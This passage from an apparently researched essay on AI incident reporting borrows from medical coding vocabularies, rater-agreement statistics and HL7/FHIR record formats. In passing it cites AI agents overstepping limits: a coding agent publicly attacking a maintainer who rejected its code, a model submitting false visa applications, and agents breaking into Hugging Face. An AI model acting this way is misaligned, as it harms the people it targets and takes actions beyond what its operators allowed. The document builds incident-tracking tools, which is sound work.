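An investigator of the filter purchase might write "agent misread the pack size", while an engineer at another shop might describe the same fault as "unit error in product search". If both records also carried the same code from a controlled vocabulary, one search would find them whatever language they were written in, and an analyst could count them.

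Outpatient departments in British hospitals often record diagnoses only as free text, without codes, so nobody has a national picture of their patients' conditions, according to Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*.

Coding takes work, though. *Coding of procedures documented by general practitioners in Swedish primary care* compares a very detailed vocabulary with a coarse Swedish one. Coding with the detailed one was slow and difficult, partly because neighbouring terms were hard to tell apart. The coarse one raised fewer questions but couldn't express what the doctors had done. Someone also has to maintain the list of codes, and a code omits any detail the list doesn't distinguish. A record should therefore keep the reporter's own words next to the code.

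### Four medical vocabularies

Medicine has several vocabularies because people built them for different jobs.

Statisticians use the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) to compare illness and death between countries and years, so each case should be counted exactly once. ICD-10 is essentially a hierarchical list of phrases and codes, and *Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping* places it in the first of three generations of medical terminology. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* explains that the newer ICD-11 adds an underlying network in which a concept can have several parents and keeps one permanent identifier.

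*SNOMED CT* is for describing individual patients in their records. It has about 300,000 codes, and its editors define many of them by their relations to other codes. Pneumococcal pneumonia, for example, is a kind of pneumonia caused by a particular bacterium. A program can follow these relations to find every lung infection without needing a list of them.

*LOINC* identifies tests and measurements, such as the concentration of sodium in blood. The result itself goes in another field.

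*MedDRA* is a vocabulary for coding the side effects of drugs. Drug companies and regulators developed it in the 1990s so that companies could submit reports electronically in a standard form. Its five levels range from more than 77,000 everyday phrases at the bottom to broad classes such as heart disorders at the top.

Suppose a patient starts a new tablet and her blood sodium falls to 128. All four vocabularies could have a part in recording this.

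| Vocabulary | Entry | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| LOINC | Sodium in serum or plasma (with 128 in a separate field) | A laboratory sending the result to a hospital |
| SNOMED CT | Hyponatraemia (low sodium), linked to related concepts | Her doctor |
| ICD-10 | "Hypo-osmolality and hyponatraemia" | A health ministry counting cases |
| MedDRA | Hyponatraemia, under metabolism and nutrition disorders | The drug's manufacturer |

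*How to design a registry for undiagnosed patients* reports that SNOMED CT had a correct code for 98% of 80 medical terms, and LOINC for 31%. LOINC can identify a sodium test but not record that the sodium was low. SNOMED CT is awkward for national statistics because a disease with two parent categories would be counted under both. Researchers who need to cover everything combine vocabularies. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* describes one such collection, whose curators choose one "standard" concept wherever two vocabularies overlap.

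An AI incident record will probably need separate lists for at least harms, causes and measured quantities such as money lost. A single list of "incident types" would put "financial loss" next to "jailbreak", and a reporter whose incident involved both would have to pick one.

### Cimino's requirements and AI's unstable terms

*Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) sets out twelve requirements that designers of medical vocabularies still use. Five are especially relevant to AI, where people use the same words for different things.

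**Each code has exactly one meaning.** Cimino's example of an ambiguous term is "MI", which can mean myocardial infarction, mitral insufficiency or medical informatics. "Hallucination" is also ambiguous. Some people use it for any false statement by a model, and others for any statement that goes beyond the model's source documents. If a model faithfully summarises a document that is wrong, only the first group would call the result a hallucination. If it adds a true fact that the document lacks, only the second group would.

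"Misalignment" is closer to Cimino's other example, "diabetes", which he considers too vague to be useful because it covers two unrelated diseases. People use "misalignment" for a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, but also for almost any unwanted behaviour. The term also implies a cause. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) labels one case "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent". In that case, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. But nobody has identified the agent's operator or its model, so the operator may have told it to attack him or her. A code for the observed behaviour, such as "agent published an attack on a person", would be safer because it doesn't assume a cause.

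**A code's meaning should never change.** Doctors used to diagnose "non-A-non-B hepatitis", and many of those patients had what we now call hepatitis C. Cimino warns against renaming the old code "hepatitis C", because some of those patients may have had something else. Similarly, if a standards body narrowed "hallucination" to unsupported statements, it would need a new code. It could mark the old one inactive but would have to keep it so that records from 2024 kept their original meaning.

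**The format has no "not elsewhere classified" code.** Such a code means "everything the list lacks", so its meaning changes whenever someone adds to the list. For example, the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted had to go under "other" in the OECD's harm types. If the OECD added "false submission to a public body", later cases of this kind would no longer go under "other", and its count would fall even if such incidents were as frequent as before. *Medical Vocabularies*, part of SNOMED's guide for editors, bans these codes.

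A public form has to accept reports of harms that aren't on its list. Reporters could choose the nearest broader code and describe in words what it leaves out. If nothing more specific fits, that code would be "harm", whose meaning doesn't change when narrower codes are added later. "Unknown" needs its own code because it describes the reporter's knowledge, not the incident.

**Codes exist at several levels of detail.** Cimino notes that a general practitioner may object to choosing from a list of diabetes subtypes, while a specialist insists on it. A customer might report that someone "got round the chatbot's rules", while a company might choose "jailbreak" and a security researcher "jailbreak by role play over several turns". If the vocabulary nests each term under the broader one before it, an analyst can count all three together.

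**The vocabulary can change without making old data unusable.** Between MedDRA versions 5.0 and 6.1, 38 of the 436 lowest-level terms in one sample changed their place in the hierarchy. In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025), a project that classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, replaced its 0–10 severity scale with a 1–5 scale. It could then reclassify its entire dataset because the underlying reports are public and a language model does the coding. A regulator with thousands of confidential reports might have only the old codes. Each code in a record should at least include its vocabulary version.

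The other seven requirements also apply to AI terms.

| Requirement | Applied to AI |
|---|---|
| A systematic way to add content | If reporters keep writing "agent altered its own logs", the maintainers have a procedure for adding it |
| Identifiers without built-in meaning | If "jailbreak" is 3.2 because "misuse" is 3, the number becomes wrong when "jailbreak" moves to "security"; 48213 would not |
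| Several parents per concept | "Jailbreak" can be under both misuse and security |
| Formal definitions | A jailbreak has a user as its actor and a prompt injection has a third party, so a program can separate them |
| Consistent views | A regulator's short menu and a developer's long one give "jailbreak" the same meaning |
| Context | "Attempted jailbreak" and "jailbreak ruled out" use the same code with a different status |
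| Recognised redundancy | A search for "invented legal citation" also finds older records coded "hallucination" plus "legal citation" |

### Measuring agreement

A vocabulary can meet all twelve requirements and still fail if two people give the same incident different codes. The simplest test is to have them code the same incidents separately and see how often they agree. They will agree on some incidents by chance, especially when there are only a few codes.

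*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose coders A and B sort 100 incidents by cause, as either "model" or "deployment".

| | B: model | B: deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: model** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **A: deployment** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The coders agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.70. Coder A chooses "model" half the time and coder B 60% of the time. If they chose at random in those proportions, both would choose "model" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and "deployment" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, meaning the coders achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse. By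 a common convention, 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial".

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If both coders said "deployment" 90% of the time at random, they would agree on 82% of incidents, and kappa would be zero. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, two raters reached more than 98% agreement on every code but one, mostly because any given diagnosis is absent from most entries. Yet kappa was at least 0.81 for only 69 of the 105 codes.

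The table is more useful than kappa for fixing a vocabulary. B chose "model" in 20 cases where A chose "deployment", and the reverse happened in 10. They may disagree about incidents like the filter purchase, in which the model made a mistake and the shop had no approval button to catch it. The vocabulary could include a rule for such cases, or let coders record both causes.

### How well medical coders agree

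Results for SNOMED CT vary widely. In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 questions and answers from medical research forms to three professional coding companies. They found no significant agreement among the companies, even with a very liberal definition of agreement. In a follow-up, *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) used a computer to check whether the differing codes were logically equivalent, but this still didn't make the data acceptably comparable. This suggests that letting each company code AI incidents as it likes and reconciling the codes later may not work.

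Del-Pinto and colleagues had a much better result. Two rheumatologists independently coded the same 291 lines from hospital letters, each line listing one or more diagnoses. Their codes matched exactly for 73% of the lines. Hardly any of this agreement can be due to chance, because they had more than 100,000 codes to choose from. Their codes matched for 82% of the lines with a single diagnosis, but for only 8% of those with several.

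Some drop was inevitable, because coders have two chances to differ on a line with two diagnoses. But if they had agreed on each diagnosis 82% of the time, they would still have matched on both about 67% of the time. Most of the difficulty must come from something else, probably from deciding how many separate findings a line contains. AI incidents nearly always have several causes, so a format should have reporters enter them one at a time, each with its own code, and include rules for splitting them.

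Exact matching is also a strict standard. In 95% of cases the two doctors' codes were within three steps of each other in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. A panel of clinicians judged 98% of the human coding good or acceptable, compared with 88% of the coding by commercial software.

The reasons for disagreement are mostly mundane. Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, had two medically trained annotators code 20 short texts, which they divided into 231 phrases. Both annotators matched the expert reference on only 50 phrases, or 21.6%. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was between 0.37 and 0.64 in the wider project, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match. They counted 247 causes of disagreement:

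| Cause | Count |
|---|---|
| Human issues, such as carelessness or missing knowledge | 156 |
| Gaps in the instructions | 38 |
| The structure of SNOMED CT | 22 |
| The wording of its terms | 22 |
| Language | 9 |

In one case an annotator read "MVT" as multivitamins when it stood for three cancer drugs. The annotators weren't required to have experience with SNOMED CT, which probably lowered the scores, but most people who report AI incidents will be beginners too. Better instructions and software may help them more than a better list of codes. *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018) tested a tool that suggests codes, using six experts and 602 items, and found that it raised the experts' agreement.

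There is surprisingly little evidence on how consistently people code with MedDRA. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, screened 520 studies and found only one that compared coders. Its two coders, who were experienced but new to MedDRA, chose different terms for 12% of 260 side effects. They differed on only about 5% at a higher level of the hierarchy, so many of the mismatched terms were closely related. An AI format could therefore require only a broad code, on which people are more likely to agree, and make the narrow code optional.

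Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the same study, a medical committee judged 8% of the codes wrong for events that the coders had found easy. In Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues' experiment, the two annotators agreed on 17 phrases for which the experts disagreed with them.

Coders may also have a reason to choose a mild term. Schroll and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, whose investigators called the drug "generally well tolerated". It later emerged that every patient they had coded under "emotional lability" had suicidal tendencies, and that they had coded other patients with suicidal tendencies under aggression or worsening depression. An AI company could code a break-in by its agent as "unexpected tool use". Outsiders could catch this only if the record included the original description.

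### Agreement on AI incidents

People who code AI incidents have less information to work from than a hospital letter provides. CSET's harm taxonomy, one of the main schemes applied to the AI Incident Database, separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen. Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 its users had coded 214 of the database's roughly 750 incidents, and that harm can be hard to assess when the reports are vague. Several car crashes may involve the same driving software but have different causes, and the reports often lack the technical details to tell them apart. Coders would then have to guess the cause, whatever vocabulary they used.

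Overlapping codes also cause avoidable disagreement. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, rightly point out that the basic fields of two large public databases include neither severity nor cause, and they propose a schema with both. But their list of causes includes both "AI misconfiguration" (for example, misconfigured settings) and "human-related AI errors" (for example, oversight errors). If an engineer enters the wrong setting and nobody checks it, one coder could reasonably choose the first and another the second.

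The MIT AI Incident Tracker avoids volunteers' inconsistency by having a language model code every incident. It has classified about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the tracker's *How is AI harming us?*. Under the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model rates each incident on 13 types of harm, using five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the types are based on CSET's taxonomy, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

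In the original process, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarised the reports and identified the harms. It then rated the severity of those harms in a second request that left out the original commentary, which had skewed earlier ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision, so a person could see where it went wrong. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The ratings varied more for harms that depend on wording than for countable harms.

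The MIT AI Incident Tracker has since published agreement figures in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, using the same instructions as the language model. Kappa was 0.31 for severity, which they rated on ten types of harm per incident, and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

These are quadratic weighted kappas, which suit ordered scales because the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. A rating of 1 against 4 carries nine times the penalty of 2 against 3. The reviewers therefore got most of the credit for ratings one point apart, and still reached only 0.31 on severity. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but agreement this low casts doubt on any chart of "severe" AI incidents by year.

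The tracker's team then compared eight language models' classifications with the consensus the two reviewers had reached after discussion. On severity, several models matched or beat the 0.31. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five schemes tested.

The tracker therefore describes its tool as comparable to two human experts. For severity, that is a modest achievement, because the experts agreed so little. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because they had to match a consensus while each human had to match another individual. A consensus is usually easier to match because discussion removes careless mistakes. The team also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test, though it plans to hold some back in a larger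 study.

One clear advantage of a model is that it can apply the same rules to every record. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. This consistency makes trends easier to compare, but a model can also repeat the same mistake across records. A record should state whether a person or a model chose each code and, if a model did, which one.

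### Recording a cause that may change

People can often see the harm on the first day, but the cause may take months to find. The harm and the cause may also concern different people. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* codes harms and failure modes separately for 499 incidents, and in most of them the harm fell on people who had not used the system. These people can describe what happened to them but have no access to the logs.

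The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* shows how much easier it can be to establish the harm than the cause. OpenAI estimated that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. Some users went to hospital or died after long conversations with ChatGPT, and their families allege that it intensified their delusions. The hospital stays and deaths can be checked, but it is harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused them, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. The database's editors put "allegedly associated" in the title, which is honest but hard for a program to use.

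Even experts with a full case file disagree about this kind of judgement. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers decided whether 50 drug reactions had been avoidable, a judgement that also requires imagining what would have happened otherwise. Their overall kappa was 0.31, and for pairs of reviewers it ranged from 0.12 to 0.75.

Some lists of causes require reporters to know still more. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* divides causes into three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm). These categories are useful to an investigator at the end of a case. But a first reporter who sees only that a chatbot gave out someone's address can't know whether an attacker was involved, and would have to guess if the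 field were required.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which volunteers have applied to 188 incidents in the AI Incident Database, has a better approach, in which coders mark whether a technical cause is *known* or only *potential*. A common format could go further and record, for every cause, how confident the coder is, what the judgement is based on, who made it, and when. For the filter purchase, the entries might accumulate like this.

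| Date | Cause | Confidence | Basis | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Unknown | – | Customer's complaint | Shop |
| 9 March | Agent misread "two" | Low | Shop repeated the request; the agent bought twelve once in five tries | Shop |
| 24 March | Search tool listed packs of six as single filters | High | Developer's log and contents of the cart | Shop and developer |
| 24 March | No approval step before payment | High | Shop's settings | Shop |

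The harm code, "financial loss", stays the same throughout. The third row replaces the second, but the second remains visible with its date so that anyone who read the record on 10 March and retrained their own model can see why the advice changed. The fourth row adds another cause without replacing any earlier row.

Confidence and basis need separate fields because an engineer may feel certain on a hunch, while a careful investigator with complete logs may be only moderately sure. "High", "medium" and "low" are likely to mean different things at different companies, so it would be better to tie the levels to evidence. "High" could require that someone has found the fault in the logs, or has removed the suspected cause and seen the fault stop.

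An analyst could then count only well-supported causes, or check how often early guesses turn out wrong. If most incidents first coded "model" were later recoded "deployment", there would be good reason to distrust the first week's figures.

### Severity and when to escalate

Agarwal and Nene's schema has four levels of severity. "Critical" includes major nationwide outages, "moderate" includes regional ones, and "low" includes minor interruptions. If a fault in an AI system cuts off all of a country's phones for two minutes, one coder could choose "critical" because the outage was nationwide and another "low" because it was brief. The scale combines extent and duration in one rating, so coders have to decide which matters more.

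DORA, the EU's rules for digital incidents in finance, keeps such dimensions separate. Gomez and colleagues list several of its thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states affected, or losses above €100,000. Two people are far more likely to agree that an outage lasted two minutes than that it was "moderate". As with the definition of an incident, an AI incident record could hold the facts (here the people affected, the duration, the countries and the money lost) and leave the judgment to each recipient. The record would also remain usable if a scale changed, as the tracker's did in 2025, because someone could recalculate the levels from the numbers.

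Numbers don't work for every harm. Mylius doesn't claim that different harms at the same level are equivalent, and it is hard to see how anyone could put a privacy violation and a broken arm on one scale. The format would still need a coded level for harms such as humiliation or distress, with worked examples for each.

Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. It goes through eight criteria:

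1. whether AI was a cause, and with what confidence
2. whether the incident is out of scope, for instance because it is military
3. whether it belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case they count as a group
5. which kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached level 4 or 5 out of 5
6. whether containing it requires several countries
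7. whether it did irreversible damage that spreads across borders
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a fault in other systems

The outcome is to escalate the incident, alert other countries, or discard it. The third criterion copies the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. The criterion lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a loss of control, although California's threshold didn't cover them.

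The paper applies the procedure to ten cases, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. One discarded case, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If investigators later found that a chatbot had explained how to make the poison, the procedure would escalate the case immediately. A procedure that starts with the cause therefore depends on someone keeping discarded records and reassessing them whenever confidence in the cause changes.

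The severity threshold was also hard to apply in two other cases. In one, users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other is the psychological harm in Incident 1253. Measured against the scale's written descriptions, both cases reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both met the severity criterion once they treated the individual events as a group. These results are hard to reconcile unless the assessors went beyond the written scale, where two assessors would be likely to differ. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have judged the cases differently, and they didn't measure agreement.

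They also suggest that severity should depend on who suffers the harm, so that a fake sexual image of a child is rated differently from one of an adult. A coded field for the age group or vulnerability of the people affected would allow for this without changing the severity level itself.

Some harms have no single moment when someone could escalate them. OpenAI reported that about 500,000 users a week, roughly 0.07% of its users at the time, had risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as an incident, it would recur every week, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest following banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot developer would report the rate regularly, and a sudden rise would trigger escalation.

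As with other faults too frequent to list one by one, such reports need to give a count for each period and the total number of users. They also need a shared vocabulary, which doesn't exist yet. OpenAI publishes figures on "risk factors for psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", and Anthropic on "disempowerment potential", meaning conversations that could weaken a user's judgement or control. The two categories overlap, but nobody can add the figures together or use them to tell which company's users are worse off.

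## A required core, optional fields and extensions

A shared vocabulary helps only if reporters fill in the fields that use it. The customer who received twelve water filters could name the shop, the date and her loss. If the form also required the model's version, she would have to abandon it or type something like "the latest one". Almost anyone can complete a small core of required fields, but the records would contain little about why the agent bought the wrong thing. Requiring more fields could capture much more, but many reporters would leave some blank or guess, and guesses do more damage than blanks because an analyst can't tell them from accurate answers.

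People who exchange medical data have faced this choice since the late 1980s and have tried four approaches. The standards organisation HL7 produced three, and a separate group, openEHR, produced the fourth.

### HL7 version 2: optional fields

HL7's founders had no particular method in mind when they began, according to Beeler (1998), in *HL7 Version 3*. They had a prototype within a year and version 2.0 a year later. When something happens in a hospital, such as an admission, one program sends a message to others. The message consists of lines of text called segments, with vertical bars between the fields. Here is an invented example:

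```
PID|||12345||Smith^Anna||19610304|F
ZPI|Y
```

The first line gives a patient's number, name, date of birth and sex. The gaps between the bars are fields the sender left empty. The second line is a local segment, which a hospital can define for itself using a name that begins with Z. At one hospital the "Y" might mean that Anna Smith has private insurance, and at another that she has a pacemaker.

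Version 2 spread widely, and by version 2.3 it had more than 300 messages and trigger events and 1,250 data elements. But the people at both ends of each connection had to agree on which optional fields to use and what they meant. Beeler reports that one connection could take an analyst many weeks, which cancels much of the time a common format is supposed to save. If the 12 AI reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared all exchanged records in this way, they would need 66 agreements, one for each pair.

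The optional fields also made rigorous testing impossible, since a nearly empty message could still comply. The OECD's framework for AI incidents has the same weakness, because 22 of its 29 fields are optional.

### HL7 version 3: one model for every message

HL7 tried to remove the ambiguity with version 3, whose method it published in January 1997. Every message had to take its content from one shared model, the Reference Information Model (RIM). A committee working on laboratory results, for example, would take the parts of the model it needed and propose changes, which representatives of all the committees would vote on. The committee would then derive a separate message format for each kind of exchange, with no optional fields. A software company could claim that its product filled a certain role, such as sending test results, and a tester could check every message that the role required.

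Smith and Ceusters (2006) argued in *HL7 RIM* that the RIM had few actual users. They thought this was partly because the model's classes had many attributes drawn from US hospital billing, so a committee in a new field such as genomics had to delete some and add others. They compared this to designing a lawnmower by deleting parts from a template for an aircraft.

The main objection was that the RIM confused things with records of things. Its class "LivingSubject" includes people and dogs, but a LivingSubject can have only two states, "normal" and "nullified". The second is for an entry that someone created in error, so it describes a record and not a living thing. The confusion matters most when a program has to decide whether two records concern the same thing. A social security number can link several records to one person, but tumours and infections rarely have identifying numbers. If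 the model describes only doctors' *observations* of tumours, a program may not be able to tell whether two observations concern the same tumour.

Mead Walker, who defended the RIM, accepted the distinction but saw no practical harm in blurring it. In an email reprinted in HL7 Watch's *Is there a difference between a person and a door?* (2006), he pointed out that anyone can see he has a moustache by looking at him or at his photograph. Smith answered that a patient's blood pressure persists and changes from hour to hour, while a reading taken at 4.07 pm also depends on cuff size and the patient's position. In *Schadow Response*, Gunther Schadow suggested reading "information about" before every class name and asked the critics for specific changes.

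Schadow's suggestion explains the odd definitions, though it doesn't provide the missing numbers for tumours. AI incidents have the same problem. The customer, the shop and the developer each have a record of the same purchase, so the format needs an identifier for the event as well as one for each record. A status of "closed" could mean that the shop has fixed its agent or that a clerk has finished the file. Walker is probably right that this ambiguity rarely confuses someone reading a single record, but it would cause errors in a program that counts thousands of them.

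Several speakers also disputed the claim about users when Smith presented his criticisms at a conference, pointing to working systems based on the RIM, according to HL7 Watch's *amia panel on future of hl7* (2006). But an HL7 insider, Grahame Grieve, later reached a similar verdict on version 3 for different reasons. In Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011), he wrote that designers had to do all the modelling at the start because later changes cost too much. He added that the resulting models were too big to implement without a large programme and highly skilled insiders.

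Grieve also argued the opposite in Health Intersections' *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011). Several national health programmes had made version 3 work, and its format for clinical documents, CDA, was very successful. Version 3 could evidently succeed where a government paid for the whole system. An AI incident format also has to work for a small shop and its customers, who have no such programme to support them.

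### FHIR and openEHR

FHIR, which HL7 began developing in 2011, divides health data into small units called resources, such as a patient, an observation or a prescription, each with its own identifier and links to others. HL7 meant the core of each resource to cover what most systems already support. HL7's *Extensibility* explains that a core meeting every valid requirement would be cumbersome, so implementers are expected to add the rest themselves. A large core would also be hard to agree on. In Health Intersections' *Why healthcare interoperability standards arent perfect* (2013), Grieve wrote that standards seldom match how practitioners want their data collected, because practitioners agree so little about it themselves.

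FHIR has two ways to adapt the core. An *extension* adds a field with a published definition. A *profile* sets the rules for a particular community. It can make an optional field required, shorten a list of codes, or require an extension. For instance, a country's hospitals could agree on a profile that requires every patient record to include a national health number.

openEHR takes the opposite course. Its clinicians write an *archetype*, which tries to include every detail that anyone might need about one subject, and users then cut it down with a *template*. The archetype for blood pressure has fields for the patient's position, the tilt of the bed and the size of the cuff, while a family doctor's template might keep only the two familiar numbers. A hospital that later wants the cuff size can use the existing field. The archetypes depend on an underlying model that the group designed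 specifically for them, as openEHR's *Why do archetypes need a suitable reference model?* explains.

Suppose the shop wants to record that its agent could pay without anyone's approval, and the format has no field for this.

| Standard | Approach | What the shop would do |
|---|---|---|
| HL7 version 2 | Optional fields and local segments | Invent a segment and explain it to each recipient |
| HL7 version 3 | One shared model, no optional fields | Wait for the committees to add it to the model |
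| FHIR | Small core, extensions and profiles | Publish an extension, or use one that someone else has published |
| openEHR | Maximal definitions, cut down for use | Use the existing field, if the experts had thought of it |

The last approach is risky for AI because the systems change quickly. Experts who wrote a maximal definition in early 2022 would be unlikely to have included payment approvals for agents. With FHIR's approach, the shop can publish an extension at once, but another shop might publish a different one for the same fact. It may be best to combine the two approaches, with a small core and one large shared extension for agents, from which each user takes the fields it needs.

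### How a receiver treats a field it doesn't know

This is how the shop's extension might look in a FHIR-style record. FHIR has no resource for AI incidents, so the names are invented.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AIIncident",
  "harmType": "financial-loss",
  "extension": [{
    "url": "(address of the definition of payment-needs-approval)",
    "valueBoolean": false
  }]
}
```

A regulator's software can store this extension's value correctly even if it doesn't recognize the extension, because "valueBoolean" shows that the value is true or false. Under HL7's rules, the software should not reject a record merely because it contains an extension. It should ignore the unknown field when processing the record and, if possible, keep it when passing the record on. If the software changes part of a record, it should remove any unknown extensions from that part, because the change may have made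 them wrong. For example, if a clerk changed "Shopping assistant 3.2" to "3.3", the entry about approval might no longer be true.

Some extensions are not safe to ignore. HL7 gives the example of an extension that turns a prescription into an "anti-prescription", an instruction *not* to take a drug. Software that skipped the extension would treat the record as an ordinary prescription. An AI company might send a regulator the record of a drill, with an extension marking it as one. If the regulator's software ignored that extension, it would count the drill as a real incident.

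FHIR requires the sender to mark such a field as a *modifier extension*. A receiver that doesn't understand it must reject the record, show a person only the readable text, ask a person to check the record, or attach a warning to any result. GoFHIR, a tool for checking FHIR files, gives a warning for an unknown ordinary extension and an error for an unknown modifier. Receivers don't always check for modifiers, though, and HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to converting records for research, warns that a conversion program that doesn't check may misinterpret data.

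HL7 advises implementers to avoid modifiers where they can, because each one limits who can process the record. A format for AI incidents could avoid most of them by including a core status field with values such as "drill" and "withdrawn".

### Whether FHIR data are interchangeable

FHIR is now widespread. In April 2025, HL7 and Firely surveyed 82 experts in 52 countries. Over 70% of the countries used FHIR for at least a few national purposes, but only a minority had made it their main national standard for exchange, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights FHIR Momentum, Ongoing Implementation Challenges* (2025). Many respondents also reported weak enforcement and mixed FHIR versions. The 2026 survey of 101 experts in 63 countries found that adoption was still growing, according to Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability* (2026).

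Using FHIR does not make data interchangeable. Two sites can record the same clinical fact in different resources, fields or codes, and can fill in the optional elements inconsistently, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026). *FHIRconnect* (2025), which links FHIR with openEHR, describes interoperability in healthcare as "largely unrealized" and adds that even hospitals with identical record software configure it differently enough to make their data inconsistent. *A Model-Driven Engineering Approach to AI-Powered Healthcare Platforms* (2025) calls full semantic interoperability "far from solved" and cites the complexity of FHIR's resources and a lack of governance.

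All three papers present tools for working with such data, so their authors have some reason to stress the difficulty. The surveys have the opposite bias, since the organisations that ran them promote FHIR. They also measured adoption rather than whether one hospital could use another's data. But HL7 itself acknowledges in its rules that local requirements are an obstacle to interoperability, however neatly an extension expresses them, and that the obstacle shrinks as more organisations share the requirement.

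Older systems add to the problem because many hospitals still run software that predates FHIR and have to translate their data into it, as *FHIR Data Mapping Quality Assessment* notes. AI developers have fewer old incident systems to convert, so they could agree on shared extensions before thousands of companies invent their own.

### ETSI's registry of formats

The first part of ETSI's specification for AI incidents instead lists the existing formats without choosing among them. (The second part is the OECD-based common container.) Anyone can publish a directory in which each entry describes one resource. An entry has five required fields: the specification version, the resource's type, name and address, and a contact. Two optional fields describe who may have access and any other useful information.

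A directory can list technical specifications, repositories of incidents, supporting information such as bills of materials, and other directories. Because directories can list each other, anyone can copy and connect them without a central authority. ETSI took this design from GCVE, a decentralised system for identifying software vulnerabilities.

ETSI found that users fell into three communities: outside groups that collect incidents, governments with their own repositories, and companies that deal with vulnerabilities in their products. A registry of repositories lets all three start sharing incident records without first agreeing on a common form. An analyst looking for incidents involving purchases by AI agents could find a consumer agency's repository and a security company's, and see which one restricts access.

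The analyst would then have to translate between the two. A registry makes formats easier to find but doesn't reduce the number of translators. It also has some of the faults of ETSI's container. The text lets a publisher describe a new type of resource in one word, but the schema accepts only the four listed types. The printed schema also lacks a comma and a closing brace, so a program can't load it.

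### Extra fields for security incidents

ETSI named a separate "Security Container" as the third part of its specification, in line with the split it had found between safety and security users. One argument for extra security fields is that none of the 29 fields in the OECD's list covers the attacker or the weakness they exploited, as Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues point out in *Position*.

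Security teams need these facts to decide whom to tell. Publishing a weakness helps defenders if many attackers already know about it, but if only a few do, it could cause more attacks before anyone has a fix. *When it comes to AI incidents* gives the example of a home security camera that fails to recognise certain faces as human. The failure harms people with those features, and a burglar could also alter his face to exploit it. The security team would want to know how easy this is, how many people know how to do it, and which other cameras share the faulty part.

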